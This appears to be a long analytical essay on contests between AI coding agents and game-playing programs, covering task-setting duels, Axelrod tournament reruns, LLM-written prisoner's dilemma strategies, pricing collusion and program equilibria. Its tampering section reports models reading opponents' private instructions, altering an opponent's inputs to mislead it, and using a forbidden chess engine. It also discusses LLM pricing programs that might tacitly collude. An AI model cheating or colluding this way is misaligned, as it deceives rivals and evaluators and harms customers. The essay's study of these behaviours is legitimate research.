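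Opus won far more often as setter with mini-swe-agent than with Claude Code. The tools may explain some of the difference, but a few unusually hard tasks could also produce it, because each participant wrote its tasks only once and reused them against every opponent. For example, nine of Nemotron's ten wins as setter came from a single task. Eight of the nine solvers that lost on that task had examined the faulty condition, and several dismissed it as a documentation problem.

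Solvers won 85.1% of the turns in which there was a task to solve. In most of the others, they left the fault in place. Minn and colleagues checked 50 of these 158 cases by hand and found 45 real misses, three valid repairs that the sealed tests had wrongly rejected, and two unclear cases.

Some of the setters' wins were luck. Minn and colleagues had setters repair 44 of their own tasks again, three times each, and the setters succeeded in 91.7% of attempts. So a setter could expect to beat a copy of itself about 8% of the time, compared with the 15% of turns that setters won against rivals.

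The design is meant to produce harder tasks as the players improve. To test this, Minn and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro solve tasks written by three successive versions of GLM. It failed on one of 12 tasks by GLM-5.1, none of 13 by GLM-5.2 and six of 14 by GLM-5.3. The newest version's tasks were clearly harder, but this is a single jump in one family of models, not a steady rise. The third session also limits difficulty, because a setter can't submit a fault that it can't find itself. If the best agents become equally good at finding faults, setters will win mostly by chance. Minn and colleagues suggest telling the agent in the third session that a fault exists, which would allow harder tasks while still proving them solvable.

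### The line between strategy and tampering

A program's expected payoff u(P, Q) depends on the author's program P, the rival's program Q and the scoring rule u. Strategy means finding a better P. An agent tampers if it changes Q or u in a way the rules don't allow, or obtains information it isn't allowed to have.

Harm to the rival doesn't distinguish tampering from legitimate play, because in a zero-sum game every good move hurts the opponent. *Fig* (2026), a study of behaviour in games with several agents, defines sabotage as deliberately reducing another agent's ability to achieve its objective, for instance by blocking resources. A snake that cuts its rival off from food fits that definition, yet it is playing BattleSnake properly.

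Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the rules permit. Reading a rival's code is part of the contest in CATArena but would be cheating in a standard CodeClash tournament. If rivals are allowed to read a program, a misleading comment in it is a bluff rather than tampering.

Appeals to the referee are harder to classify. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies agents that can report one another for breaking rules. It counts a report as clear abuse only if the agent states a competitive motive, such as eliminating a rival. This criterion avoids punishing honest reports, but it misses agents that have such a motive and don't state it.

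### Planted chances to interfere

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measures tampering by planting opportunities for it. Its eight two-player games include Battleship, an auction and several negotiations. Language models choose every move themselves, and they also have a folder of notes and summaries of past games. One planted file contains the opponent's private instructions. Anything written to a second file is added to what the opponent reads each turn. The software records every use of either file, so nobody has to judge from a transcript whether a model tampered.

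Each run consists of three games in a row. The table shows, for each file, the share of runs in which a model used it at least once.

| Model | Read the opponent's instructions | Altered what the opponent reads |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 60.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 28.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Codex | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 25.7% | 0% |
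| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Five others, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all twelve | 17.5% | 3.8% |

Almost all these rates are multiples of 1/35, so 2.9% represents a single run. Gemini accounts for about two thirds of the alterations, and the other eleven models have an average rate of 1.3%.

Altering files is stronger evidence of cheating than reading them. The prompt told models to follow the rules of the game, but it also pointed them to the folder and didn't say which files were off limits. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open the instructions out of curiosity. It is harder to alter the opponent's files innocently, and in some records the model explained that it wanted to mislead the other player or make it accept a bad offer.

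Roth and colleagues also varied whether the prompt described the opponent as very weak, very capable, or cutting-edge, or didn't describe it at all. For most of the five models they tested, this changed the rate of tampering by less than one standard error. Differences between models and between games were much larger. But each model played only 15 to 45 runs per description, so the standard error of a 25% rate would be roughly 6 to 11 percentage points. So a large effect is unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a modest one.

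Newer models vary even more. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had agents play chess or Go against another model from a favourable position. The files contained a clue that led to a strong game engine. Trying to use the engine counted as cheating, but finding the clue did not. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to use it, while GPT-6 Astra tried in 25% of games, GPT-6 Sol in 82% and Grok 4.7 in all of them.

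These rates depend as much on the set-up as on the model. With different tools, Astra's rate rose from 25% to 57.5%. Another researcher had asked agents in a chess test to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues instead asked them to show their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply.

### When a win shows skill

Undetected tampering can distort a ranking considerably. Suppose an agent cheats in 30% of its matches, winning 90% of those and half of the rest. It wins 62% overall, which makes it look 85 Elo points stronger than an equally skilled honest rival. An observer who sees only the results can't tell whether the extra wins came from cheating or better strategy.

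To deal with this, Roth and colleagues also report a win rate for the games without a detected hack. This is better than the raw rate, but it can overstate the ability of an agent that cheats when it is struggling. In their single-player games, most models cheated more as the task got harder, so the remaining games may be the easier ones. Replaying the same games without the opportunity to cheat would give a fairer comparison.

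An arena can also be designed to block known ways of cheating. Before scoring a repair, Wei and colleagues restore the original test files, so a solver gains nothing by editing them. They also delete the project's version history, which might contain the answer. Telling agents not to cheat is less reliable. In Roth and colleagues' single-player games, an explicit ban reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Planted files catch only the agents that use them, and Phan and colleagues note that an agent that ignores them may still cheat in other ways.

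## Cooperation and collusion in repeated games and markets

Two programs have nothing to gain from cooperating in a zero-sum match, but in the prisoner's dilemma each earns 3 points if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. A program that plays only once still earns more by defecting. If the game repeats, a program can base its next move on its rival's last one, and so reward cooperation and punish defection.

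### When punishment is enough

Grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, is the harshest version. Suppose both programs use it, and after each round the game continues with probability δ. A program that keeps cooperating expects to earn

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

and one that defects from the start expects

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating earns at least as many points as defecting when δ is at least one half. Defecting gains 2 points immediately but loses 2 points in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if the program can expect an average of at least one more round. In general, the threshold for δ is (T − R) / (T − P), which here is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

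A milder punishment sustains cooperation only if the game is likely to last longer. Tit for tat copies the opponent's last move, so a program can defect against it once, cooperate in the next round and then return to mutual cooperation. Over those two rounds it earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. The gain of 2 is certain, but the loss of 3 comes only if there is a next round, so δ must be at least two thirds to deter the defection.

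Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they know, both programs defect in that round because no punishment can follow. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens in the one before it, they have no reason to cooperate in that earlier round either, and the same reasoning applies to each round back to the first.

A long and uncertain future doesn't guarantee cooperation. If one program always defects, the other does best by defecting too, so mutual defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ.

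### Axelrod's tournaments, rerun

Axelrod's tournaments tested which strategies do well when the opponents are programs that other people have written. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. It also won the second, which had 63. In the second tournament, Axelrod kept the length of the matches secret so that nobody could plan for the last round. The announced chance of a match ending after each move was 0.346%, which puts δ at about 0.997.

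Tit for Tat never outscored an opponent in a match. It defects only after its opponent has, so it never defects more often than its opponent and at best ties. It still came first because Axelrod ranked the programs by their average payoff, and it earned close to 3 points a round against most of the field. In a CodeClash tournament, which counts only wins, it would never win a round against a working program.

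The code that ran Axelrod's second tournament is lost, but the entries survive in Fortran. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repeats, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so different random numbers could easily have produced a different winner.

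A single line of code may explain the largest change in rank. An entry named Champion came second in 1980 but 12th in the repeats. Knight and colleagues found that it never reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves, so the count could carry over from one match to the next. They fixed this before running the repeats. Nobody knows whether the fault affected the 1980 result.

Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but it also has ways to escape a run of mutual defections, and every 25 turns it checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile. These additions helped little in a field where programs cooperated 75% of the time. They helped more when Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of flipping between cooperation and defection. Tit for Tat then fell behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth.

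Tit for Tat does badly with such noise because it retaliates against accidental defections as well as deliberate ones. After one accidental defection, two copies of it take turns defecting until another accident changes the pattern. Over a long match they spend equal time in each of the four combinations of moves, so their average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, however rare the accidents are.

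Results also depend on the field of opponents. When Knight and colleagues combined the original entries with 209 newer strategies, the best original entry, Borufsen's program, finished 16th. Most of the strategies above it came from machine learning and exploited weak opponents, which Tit for Tat doesn't do. When the researchers added one newer strategy at a time, Tit for Tat won 85% of the tournaments. They call this a substantial increase over 63%, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 85% comes from results averaged over 250 repeats, which removes most of the luck that had let other programs win.

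### Strategies written by language models

People wrote Axelrod's entries to get a high score. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when language models write the strategies for users who want different things. They told ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and ChatGPT-4o then turned all of them into Python. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, with and without a 10% chance that each move would flip.

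The table gives the average payoff per round for the simplest of three prompts. It omits the neutral programs because they behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones.

| Program | Opponent | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-4o, noise | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.5, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.51 |
| Aggressive | Cooperative | 2.09 | 2.17 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
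| Cooperative | Aggressive | 1.55 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |

Without noise, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive programs beat its cooperative ones by 2.09 to 1.55, but they would have earned 3.00 by cooperating. Claude's aggressive programs barely beat their opponents, because the cooperative programs soon retaliated and both sides ended up defecting.

Against an aggressive opponent, however, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive programs earned more than its cooperative ones, 1.81 to 1.55. A user who expects everyone else to choose aggression therefore has a reason to choose it too, although everyone would earn more if they all chose cooperation.

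Noise hurt Claude's cooperative programs more than ChatGPT-4o's. Claude's averaged 2.07 against each other, less than the 2.25 that two copies of Tit for Tat would get. ChatGPT-4o's averaged 2.62, so they must have been more forgiving. Two programs that always try to cooperate would average 2.89. Willis and colleagues infer that Claude's cooperative programs both defected in about half of all rounds, but an average of 2.07 is consistent with anything from 29% to 47%, depending on how often only one of them defected.

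Two other prompts changed the results. One had the model criticise its strategy and rewrite it, and the other described a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, without any game theory. (An early version of the second prompt concerned scientists who could share or hide their findings. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers changed the scientists to commercial engineers.)

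After ChatGPT-4o criticized and rewrote its programs, the aggressive ones earned 2.57 against cooperative ones, up from 2.09, and the cooperative programs' payoff in the same matches rose from 1.55 to 2.53. The rewritten programs did better mainly by cooperating more, and they barely exploited their opponents. Willis and colleagues warn that the aggressive programs' gain could be dangerous because it makes aggression more viable, but it is hard to see it as a greater capacity for aggression.

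### Selection for high scorers

If companies keep the programs that earn the most and drop the others, the mix of programs will change over time. Replicator dynamics is the standard model of this process in a very large population. Let x_i be the share of programs of type i, f_i their average payoff against the current mix, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

rate of change of x_i = x_i × (f_i − f̄)

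A type that earns more than average spreads, and one that earns less shrinks. As the mix changes, so do the payoffs.

ChatGPT-4o's payoffs without noise provide an example. If a share x of the population is aggressive and the rest is cooperative, the average payoffs are

- aggressive: 1.81x + 2.09(1 − x)
- cooperative: 1.55x + 3.00(1 − x)

These are equal when x is about 0.78. Above that share, aggressive programs take over. Below it, they die out because cooperative programs meet one another often enough to make up for their losses.

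Willis and colleagues used a related model called a Moran process, which suits small groups. Twelve players, each with one of the three sets of instructions, play each other. A copy of one player then replaces another player chosen at random, and players with higher total payoffs are more likely to be copied. This repeats until all twelve have the same instructions. The outcome depends heavily on chance, so the researchers ran each condition 100 times.

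When runs started with four players of each kind, aggressive players took over in 14% of the runs with ChatGPT-4o's programs and 4% of those with Claude's. Each kind would have taken over in a third of the runs if payoffs had made no difference, so selection worked against aggression. When runs started with eight aggressive players, these took over in 66% of ChatGPT-4o's runs, almost exactly their starting share of 67%.

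Replicator dynamics would have predicted that the aggressive players would die out, since their 67% share is below the threshold. The result differed because the group was small. A player doesn't play against itself, so a cooperative player in this group meets eight aggressive players, two neutral ones and only one other cooperative player. With so few cooperative partners, it averages 1.94 points a round, the same as an aggressive player. Selection therefore favoured neither type at the start, and the outcome was left to chance.

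Noise helped aggression in most conditions, though it didn't make aggressive programs earn more than cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes aggression harder to detect, because a defection might be an accident. The payoffs also point to a simpler reason, which is that accidents destroyed much of what cooperative players earned from each other. In a balanced group of Claude's programs, a cooperative player was 65% more likely than an aggressive one to be copied without noise, but only 24% more likely with it. Aggression took over in 15% of the runs with noise, up from 4% without it.

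### Newer models

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition. The table gives the share of runs in which aggression took over. Each range covers the same three prompts.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–23% | 24–29% | 12–59% | 60–64% |
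| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2–24% | 20–40% | 24–65% | 61–77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14–27% | 31–36% | 36–62% | 63–70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2–12% | 14–31% | 22–46% | 52–66% |
| Aggressive share at the start | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

In every case without noise, aggression took over less often than its starting share would predict. Noise removed most of that disadvantage. With both noise and an aggressive majority, three of the twelve combinations of model and prompt ended above 67%, although Zúñiga Bolívar counts two. The third ended at 70%, and chance could explain a difference that small.

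Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model is the strongest correlate of the outcome, but in some conditions the prompt mattered at least as much. With an aggressive majority and no noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6's result ranged from 12% to 59% depending on the prompt, a wider gap than between any two models given the same prompt. Google's two models also differed considerably from each other.

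The 500 runs reduce the effect of chance in the selection process but not in the writing of the programs, because every run for a given model and prompt draws on the same 75 strategies. Another set of strategies from the same model might give a different result. Each company's model also wrote the Python for its own strategies this time, so coding errors could account for some of the differences.

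However, Zúñiga Bolívar notes that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group in a later study by Willis and colleagues, which used hundreds of agents and a different form of selection.

In all of these experiments, selection rewards total payoff. A contest that copied the winners of individual matches would instead favour ChatGPT-4o's aggressive programs, which beat cooperative opponents head to head. So whether competition between programs encourages cooperation depends on what it rewards, which differs between programming arenas and markets.

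### An arena and a market

Yang and colleagues intend CodeClash to represent competitive software development in general, not just games. They point out that developers work towards broad goals, such as more revenue or fewer departing users, and have to decide for themselves what to change. Developers release a version, study what happened and try again. A CodeClash agent does the same, unlike an agent that is fixing a reported bug.

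The comparison is good for the work that a developer does between releases. It is weaker for the competition itself.

| | Programming arena | Software market |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | Fixed, so one side's win is the other's loss | Total sales can grow or shrink |
| Score | A known rule, applied after every round | Profit, which depends on prices, costs and future sales |
| Release | All programs at the same time | Each company picks its moment and can wait for a rival |
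| Users | None, and each match starts afresh | Often stay with a product they already use |
| Copying | Depends on whether the arena reveals code | Rivals can see and imitate many features |

The fixed prize has the largest effect. Suppose two companies each sell a note-taking app to 1,000 users. Both improve their apps, and 800 people who had used paper now buy one. If these new users split evenly, each company gains 400. In an arena, two agents that each win half their rounds will still do so if both improve by the same amount.

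Small differences in quality matter less when users tend to stay with a product. In CodeClash, a program that wins 501 of 1,000 games wins the round. A note-taking app that is slightly better than its rival may attract few of the rival's users, because moving years of notes takes more effort than the improvement is worth. A company can therefore survive a release bad enough to lose a CodeClash round, but a newcomer with a better product may fail.

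Copying can discourage investment. Suppose a new feature costs 30 to build and brings in 50 if no rival has it, but only 20 once a rival has copied it. A company that expects to be copied quickly would lose 10 by building the feature, so it may wait for its rival to build it. If both companies wait, users don't get the feature. An arena agent doesn't have this reason to hold back, because its edit phases recur on schedule and it gains nothing by leaving turns unused.

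The arena has no prices, so a weak snake can't compensate the way a company with a weaker product can, by charging less and still making a profit.

An obvious objection to CodeClash's claim is that its arenas are small and zero-sum. The six in the main experiment are all games. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the arenas are smaller and more self-contained than most real software systems, and they would like to add larger ones with several goals at once, such as city planning or cybersecurity. The notes for *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks*, a Latent Space podcast interview with John Yang recorded in late 2025, also mention economic tasks, such as maximising a country's output.

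The paper's discussion of limitations doesn't address the zero-sum scoring, and larger arenas would not fix it. Two agents could manage simulated cities of any size, but if the only result is which city did better, they can't both gain from a trade. For both to gain, an arena would have to score each agent on its own results, as the prisoner's dilemma tournaments do. The agents' habits between rounds, such as rewriting a program without reading the logs, would be a problem under any scoring, and in a software company too.

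### A market for deliveries

Danassis and Goel (2025), in *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, built a contest in which each program runs a delivery company with two vehicles. Two companies bid for 50 parcels, one at a time, by stating the payment they want for delivering each one. The lower bidder wins the parcel and is paid its bid. After the last auction, the companies plan their routes. A company's profit is the sum of its winning bids minus its driving costs.

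Bidding is difficult because the cost of delivering a parcel depends on what else the company is carrying. Suppose driving from Geneva to Zurich costs 100, and a second parcel on the same route adds only 10. A rival with no vehicle on that route would have to pay the full 100 for either parcel. A company that wins the first parcel with a bid of 90 loses 10, but it can then bid 99 for the second, still undercut the rival and gain 89. The programs receive the probability of each route in advance and their rival's bids after every auction, but they don't receive advance information about which parcels will come next.

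Most of the programs, 40 in all, were written by four language models from 2025: GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. Each model wrote two programs for each of five prompts. Their opponents included 12 programs by graduate students from a 2020 course and five simple ones by members of the laboratory that ran the course. In each of 12 tournaments, on maps of four countries, every pair played twice so that each program could run both companies.

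Students' programs took the top five places, and the best of them won 96.6% of its matches. The best model-written program, by GPT-5, came sixth and won 85.2%. A program that estimated an average cost at the start and then bid the same amount for every parcel finished above 33 of the 40 model-written programs and four of the 12 student programs.

The comparison favours the students in some ways and the models in others. The 12 student programs were a selection of the course's best, whereas the 40 model-written ones included weak efforts. The students also had two to three weeks. But Danassis and Goel had the models fix their programs until no known bugs remained, and threw away many that they couldn't fix. They left the students' bugs in place, and one student's program crashed 184 times.

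Two programs from the same model and prompt could perform very differently. When GPT-5 criticised its own draft and rewrote it, the two resulting programs won 22% and 75% of their matches. With only two attempts per prompt, the results are weak evidence about which prompt works best. A user who could test several drafts against each other would do much better than one who accepted the first.

In another test, Danassis and Goel gave the winning student's code to GPT-5 Pro and asked for improvements, and the new version came tenth. Several CATArena agents had made their programs worse in the same way, by revising code without checking it against the old version.

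It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from bidding. In an earlier test without auctions, the models' programs only had to plan deliveries, and their profits ranged from 19% above to 194% below those of a deliberately basic program. A company with poor routes has higher costs and will lose money or auctions however well it understands its rival. Giving every program the same route planner would isolate the effect of bidding.

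The models also wrote code in response to prompts, with error messages and at most a little feedback from test matches, while a current coding agent in AAArena can run matches and study replays on its own. The agents that came first against human programs in AAArena are also newer, so the students' lead may not have lasted.

Danassis and Goel rank the programs by matches won, and the company with the higher profit wins the match, so the contest is again zero-sum. If both companies doubled their bids, the auction would pay them twice as much, but neither would win more matches. The programs therefore had no reason to keep prices high together, and the tournament can't show whether they would in a market where companies keep their profits.

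### How prices can stay high

Keeping prices high is the market version of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two sellers offer the same product to 100 customers in each round. Customers will pay up to 10 and buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each sale costs the seller 4. Prices are whole numbers, so the lowest profitable price is 5.

| | Rival charges 10 | Rival undercuts at 9 | Both charge 5 |
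|---|---|---|---|
| **Profit of a seller charging 10** | 300 | 0 | – |
| **Profit of a seller undercutting at 9** | 500 | 250 | – |
| **Profit of a seller charging 5** | – | – | 50 |

If a price cut leads both sellers to charge 5 from then on, a seller that undercuts gains 200 once and loses 250 in every later round. The threshold for δ is (500 − 300) / (500 − 50), or about 0.44. With ten sellers, each earns only 60 at the high price but can still take all the customers by undercutting, so the threshold rises to about 0.90. High prices are therefore easier to sustain when there are few sellers.

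Software can also make collusive prices easier to sustain by responding faster to price cuts. If a seller checks its rival's price once a month, the rival can cut its price and gain up to a month of extra sales before the seller responds. A program that checks every minute can respond almost immediately, so the rival has little to gain from cutting its price.

Economists call collusion tacit when sellers reach it without communicating. In an explicit agreement, sellers promise each other to keep prices up or to divide the customers between them. Competition law in the United States and the European Union bans such agreements, but companies generally don't break it just by watching each other's prices and responding independently.

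Equal prices don't show which of these is happening, or whether there is any collusion. One of the simple programs in the delivery contest estimates its own cost and its rival's, then bids the higher of the two. If two copies estimated correctly, they would make identical bids for every parcel. This would be ordinary competition, because the company with the lower cost asks for as much as it can without letting its rival profitably undercut it.

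A better test is to replace one seller's program with one that always charges 10. The other seller could then earn more by charging 9, without facing retaliation. If its program stays at 10 even after many rounds, it is giving up profit that a competing seller would take. Researchers could also have the replacement cut its price for one round and then return to 10. A program that punishes price cuts will keep its own price low for a while, although it could sell at a higher one. With access to the source code, researchers could look for the punishment rule directly.

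The prisoner's dilemma experiments suggest that language models can write such rules without being asked to collude. The neutral programs by ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written without instructions to cooperate, still cooperated with each other in almost every round when there was no noise. Most started by cooperating and then followed something like tit for tat. If two competing companies asked the same model for a pricing program, both might receive a version of this rule without contacting each other.

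That is a reason to test whether pricing programs collude, but it isn't evidence that they do. Willis and colleagues gave their models a famous game with two moves, in which each player sees exactly what the other did. A seller has many prices to choose from and no obvious one to settle on. It may also be unable to see a rival's private discounts, so when its sales fall, it can't tell whether the rival has secretly cut prices or customers have lost interest. This uncertainty resembles the noise that did so much damage to Claude's cooperative programs. Sellers that could read each other's pricing code would not have to guess whether a rival had cut its prices.

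Cooperation also affects different people in the two settings. In the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, only the two players receive payoffs, and both are better off when both cooperate. In the pricing example, the sellers' joint profit rises from 100 to 600 per round when they charge 10 instead of 5, and the whole 500 comes from their customers. All 100 customers still buy at 10. In a market where some people would pay no more than 7, those people would stop buying, and nobody would gain what they lost. In the delivery market, whoever pays for the deliveries would bear the cost of high bids.

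Rivals can also cooperate in ways that help their customers, for example by agreeing on a file format that lets people switch between their products. Easier switching tends to push prices down. Such an agreement and price-fixing may both raise the two companies' profits, so a payoff table needs to include the customers as well as the companies to show the difference.

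## Programs that read each other's source code

In a repeated game, a program can deter defection by punishing it in a later round. A single prisoner's dilemma has no later round, so two programs that can't read each other's code each do best by defecting, and both get 1 point. If each can read the other's code before moving, it can respond to a defection the other is about to commit.

In an open-source game, each program receives the other's source code as input and returns a move. Write p_1(p_2) for the move that program p_1 makes after reading p_2. Player 1's payoff is then

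u_1( p_1(p_2), p_2(p_1) )

and player 2's payoff has the same form. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave that name to a Nash equilibrium of such a game, a set of programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one.

### Cooperating only with copies

Tennenholtz begins with a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The table shows what a player can get against this program in a single prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs.

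| The player submits | The rule's move | The player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | cooperate | 3 |
| A different program that defects | defect | 1 |
| A different program that cooperates | defect | 0 |

The best response to this program is a copy of it, since any other response earns at most 1. Two copies therefore form an equilibrium in which both players get 3. R. Preston McAfee described the same program in 1984, and other researchers have rediscovered it since. The program works because a computer can run a program and also compare its text with another program's.

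But comparing texts is fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, who has worked on several repairs, discussed the problem with Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. One extra space makes the comparison fail. It also fails if one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 3. To avoid this, the players have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

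A looser comparison is easy to exploit. In a tournament Filan entered, programs could read each other's source code, and many looked for a piece of text that announced cooperation. A program can contain that text and defect anyway. Oesterheld recalled that the winner of an earlier tournament had done roughly this.

### Proving what the rival will do

A program can avoid these problems by responding to what its rival will do rather than to how the rival's code is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs of up to k characters for one that shows the rival will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

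An extra space in the rival's code hardly affects such a proof. DUPOC also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided DUPOC's proof rules are sound, meaning they prove only true statements.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Both proof searches would seem bound to fail, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members what the two programs would do, around 95% expected them to defect.

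This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" for some statement X, then it can also prove X itself. A system can't generally prove that its own proofs are reliable, so for most statements it can't prove the "if" sentence. The theorem therefore doesn't let a system prove everything.

For two copies of DUPOC, it can. Let X be the statement "both programs cooperate".

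1. Suppose X has a proof short enough for the programs to find.
2. Each program would find it and learn that the other will cooperate, so each would cooperate.
3. So if X has such a proof, X is true. This much can be proved from the code alone.
4. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof. Researchers first applied it to this problem in 2014, using hypothetical programs with unlimited running time. Critch and colleagues rely on a later version that covers proofs of limited length, which is why k has to be large enough.

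They call the result a self-fulfilling prophecy, and such a prophecy can also be bad. If X is "both programs defect", the same five steps show that two copies of CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", will prove that they are going to defect, and then do so. The two copies get 1 point each, while the two suspicious programs get 3 each, even though CUPOD looks more generous because it gives its rival the benefit of the doubt.

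Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled this with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026). Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DUPOC turns it into CUPOD. In their proof system, making the same swap throughout a proof gives another valid proof of equal length, so the two programs' proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that it would cooperate, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects by default and gets 5, while CUPOD cooperates by default and gets 0.

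The argument works only if the proof system treats the two moves alike, and Duclaux and colleagues designed theirs to do so. They also checked their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean code.

### Running the rival's program

When the rival program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. But it is still possible to run the program and see what it does.

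The obvious version is a program that runs its rival and copies the move. Against a copy of itself, this program never finishes, because every run starts another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem with a small random element:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the rival.
2. Otherwise, run the rival's program against this one and copy its move.

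When two copies meet, each run ends the chain of simulations with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, the chain contains nine simulated runs on average. It always ends with a program that cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every earlier program copies that move, so both players cooperate every time and get 3 each.

A rival that always defects meets cooperation only with probability ε. It gets 5 in that case and 1 otherwise, so on average it earns

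5ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is less than 3 whenever ε is below one half. With ε = 0.1, the defector earns only 1.4.

But always defecting isn't necessarily the most tempting deviation. Suppose the rival cooperates with probability q and makes a new random draw each time it runs. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q, and the rival earns an average of

3qc + (1 − q)(1 + 4c)

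With ε = 0.4, always defecting earns 2.6 and always cooperating earns 3, but cooperating five times in six earns about 3.02. Always cooperating is the best response only if ε is at most one third. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit to two thirds.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat. The simulated runs take the place of earlier rounds, and 1 − ε takes the place of δ, the chance that a repeated game continues. Tit for tat deters permanent defection if δ is at least one half and a single defection if δ is at least two thirds. These thresholds match the upper limits of one half and one third for ε.

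A smaller ε makes the chains of simulations longer, but a program with a larger ε loses more to defectors. Oesterheld suggests that a program could often skip the chain by recognising in advance how it must end.

Simulation becomes much harder with three players. If each program runs both of the others, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, which leads to more than 350 runs by the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels remain. Each program passes a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so the process has to end. They proved that without a shared list, simulation can't produce every equilibrium that comparing texts can.

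In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proved that the repaired programs, DUPOC and his own, also cooperate with each other. If DUPOC cooperates, his program does too, either at random or by copying. A proof that his program cooperates would therefore make DUPOC cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion true, so Löb's theorem applies again. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can't reach mutual cooperation with either.

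Both programs cooperate even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 3 when they could earn 5 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the rival would defect against a program that always defects. Oesterheld told Filan that exploiting unconditional cooperators is less safe than it looks, because another program may be running a simulation to find out how its rival treats such cooperators.

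### Bad equilibria, costly checks and hidden code

Reading code makes cooperation possible in equilibrium, along with many other outcomes. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither player can gain by changing only its own program. More generally, players who choose their moves independently, at random if necessary, can produce a range of average payoffs. Tennenholtz proved that a given set of these payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

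Some of these equilibria are very unequal. In Oesterheld's example, one player's program always cooperates and the other's cooperates 60% of the time. With the usual payoffs, the first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player still has no reason to change programs, because the second player's program would detect the change and always defect, leaving the first player with at most 1. The second player's program could even cooperate only a third of the time, which would make the average payoffs 1 and about 4.33. The theory therefore doesn't predict that players who can read each other's code will share the gains fairly, or that they will cooperate at all.

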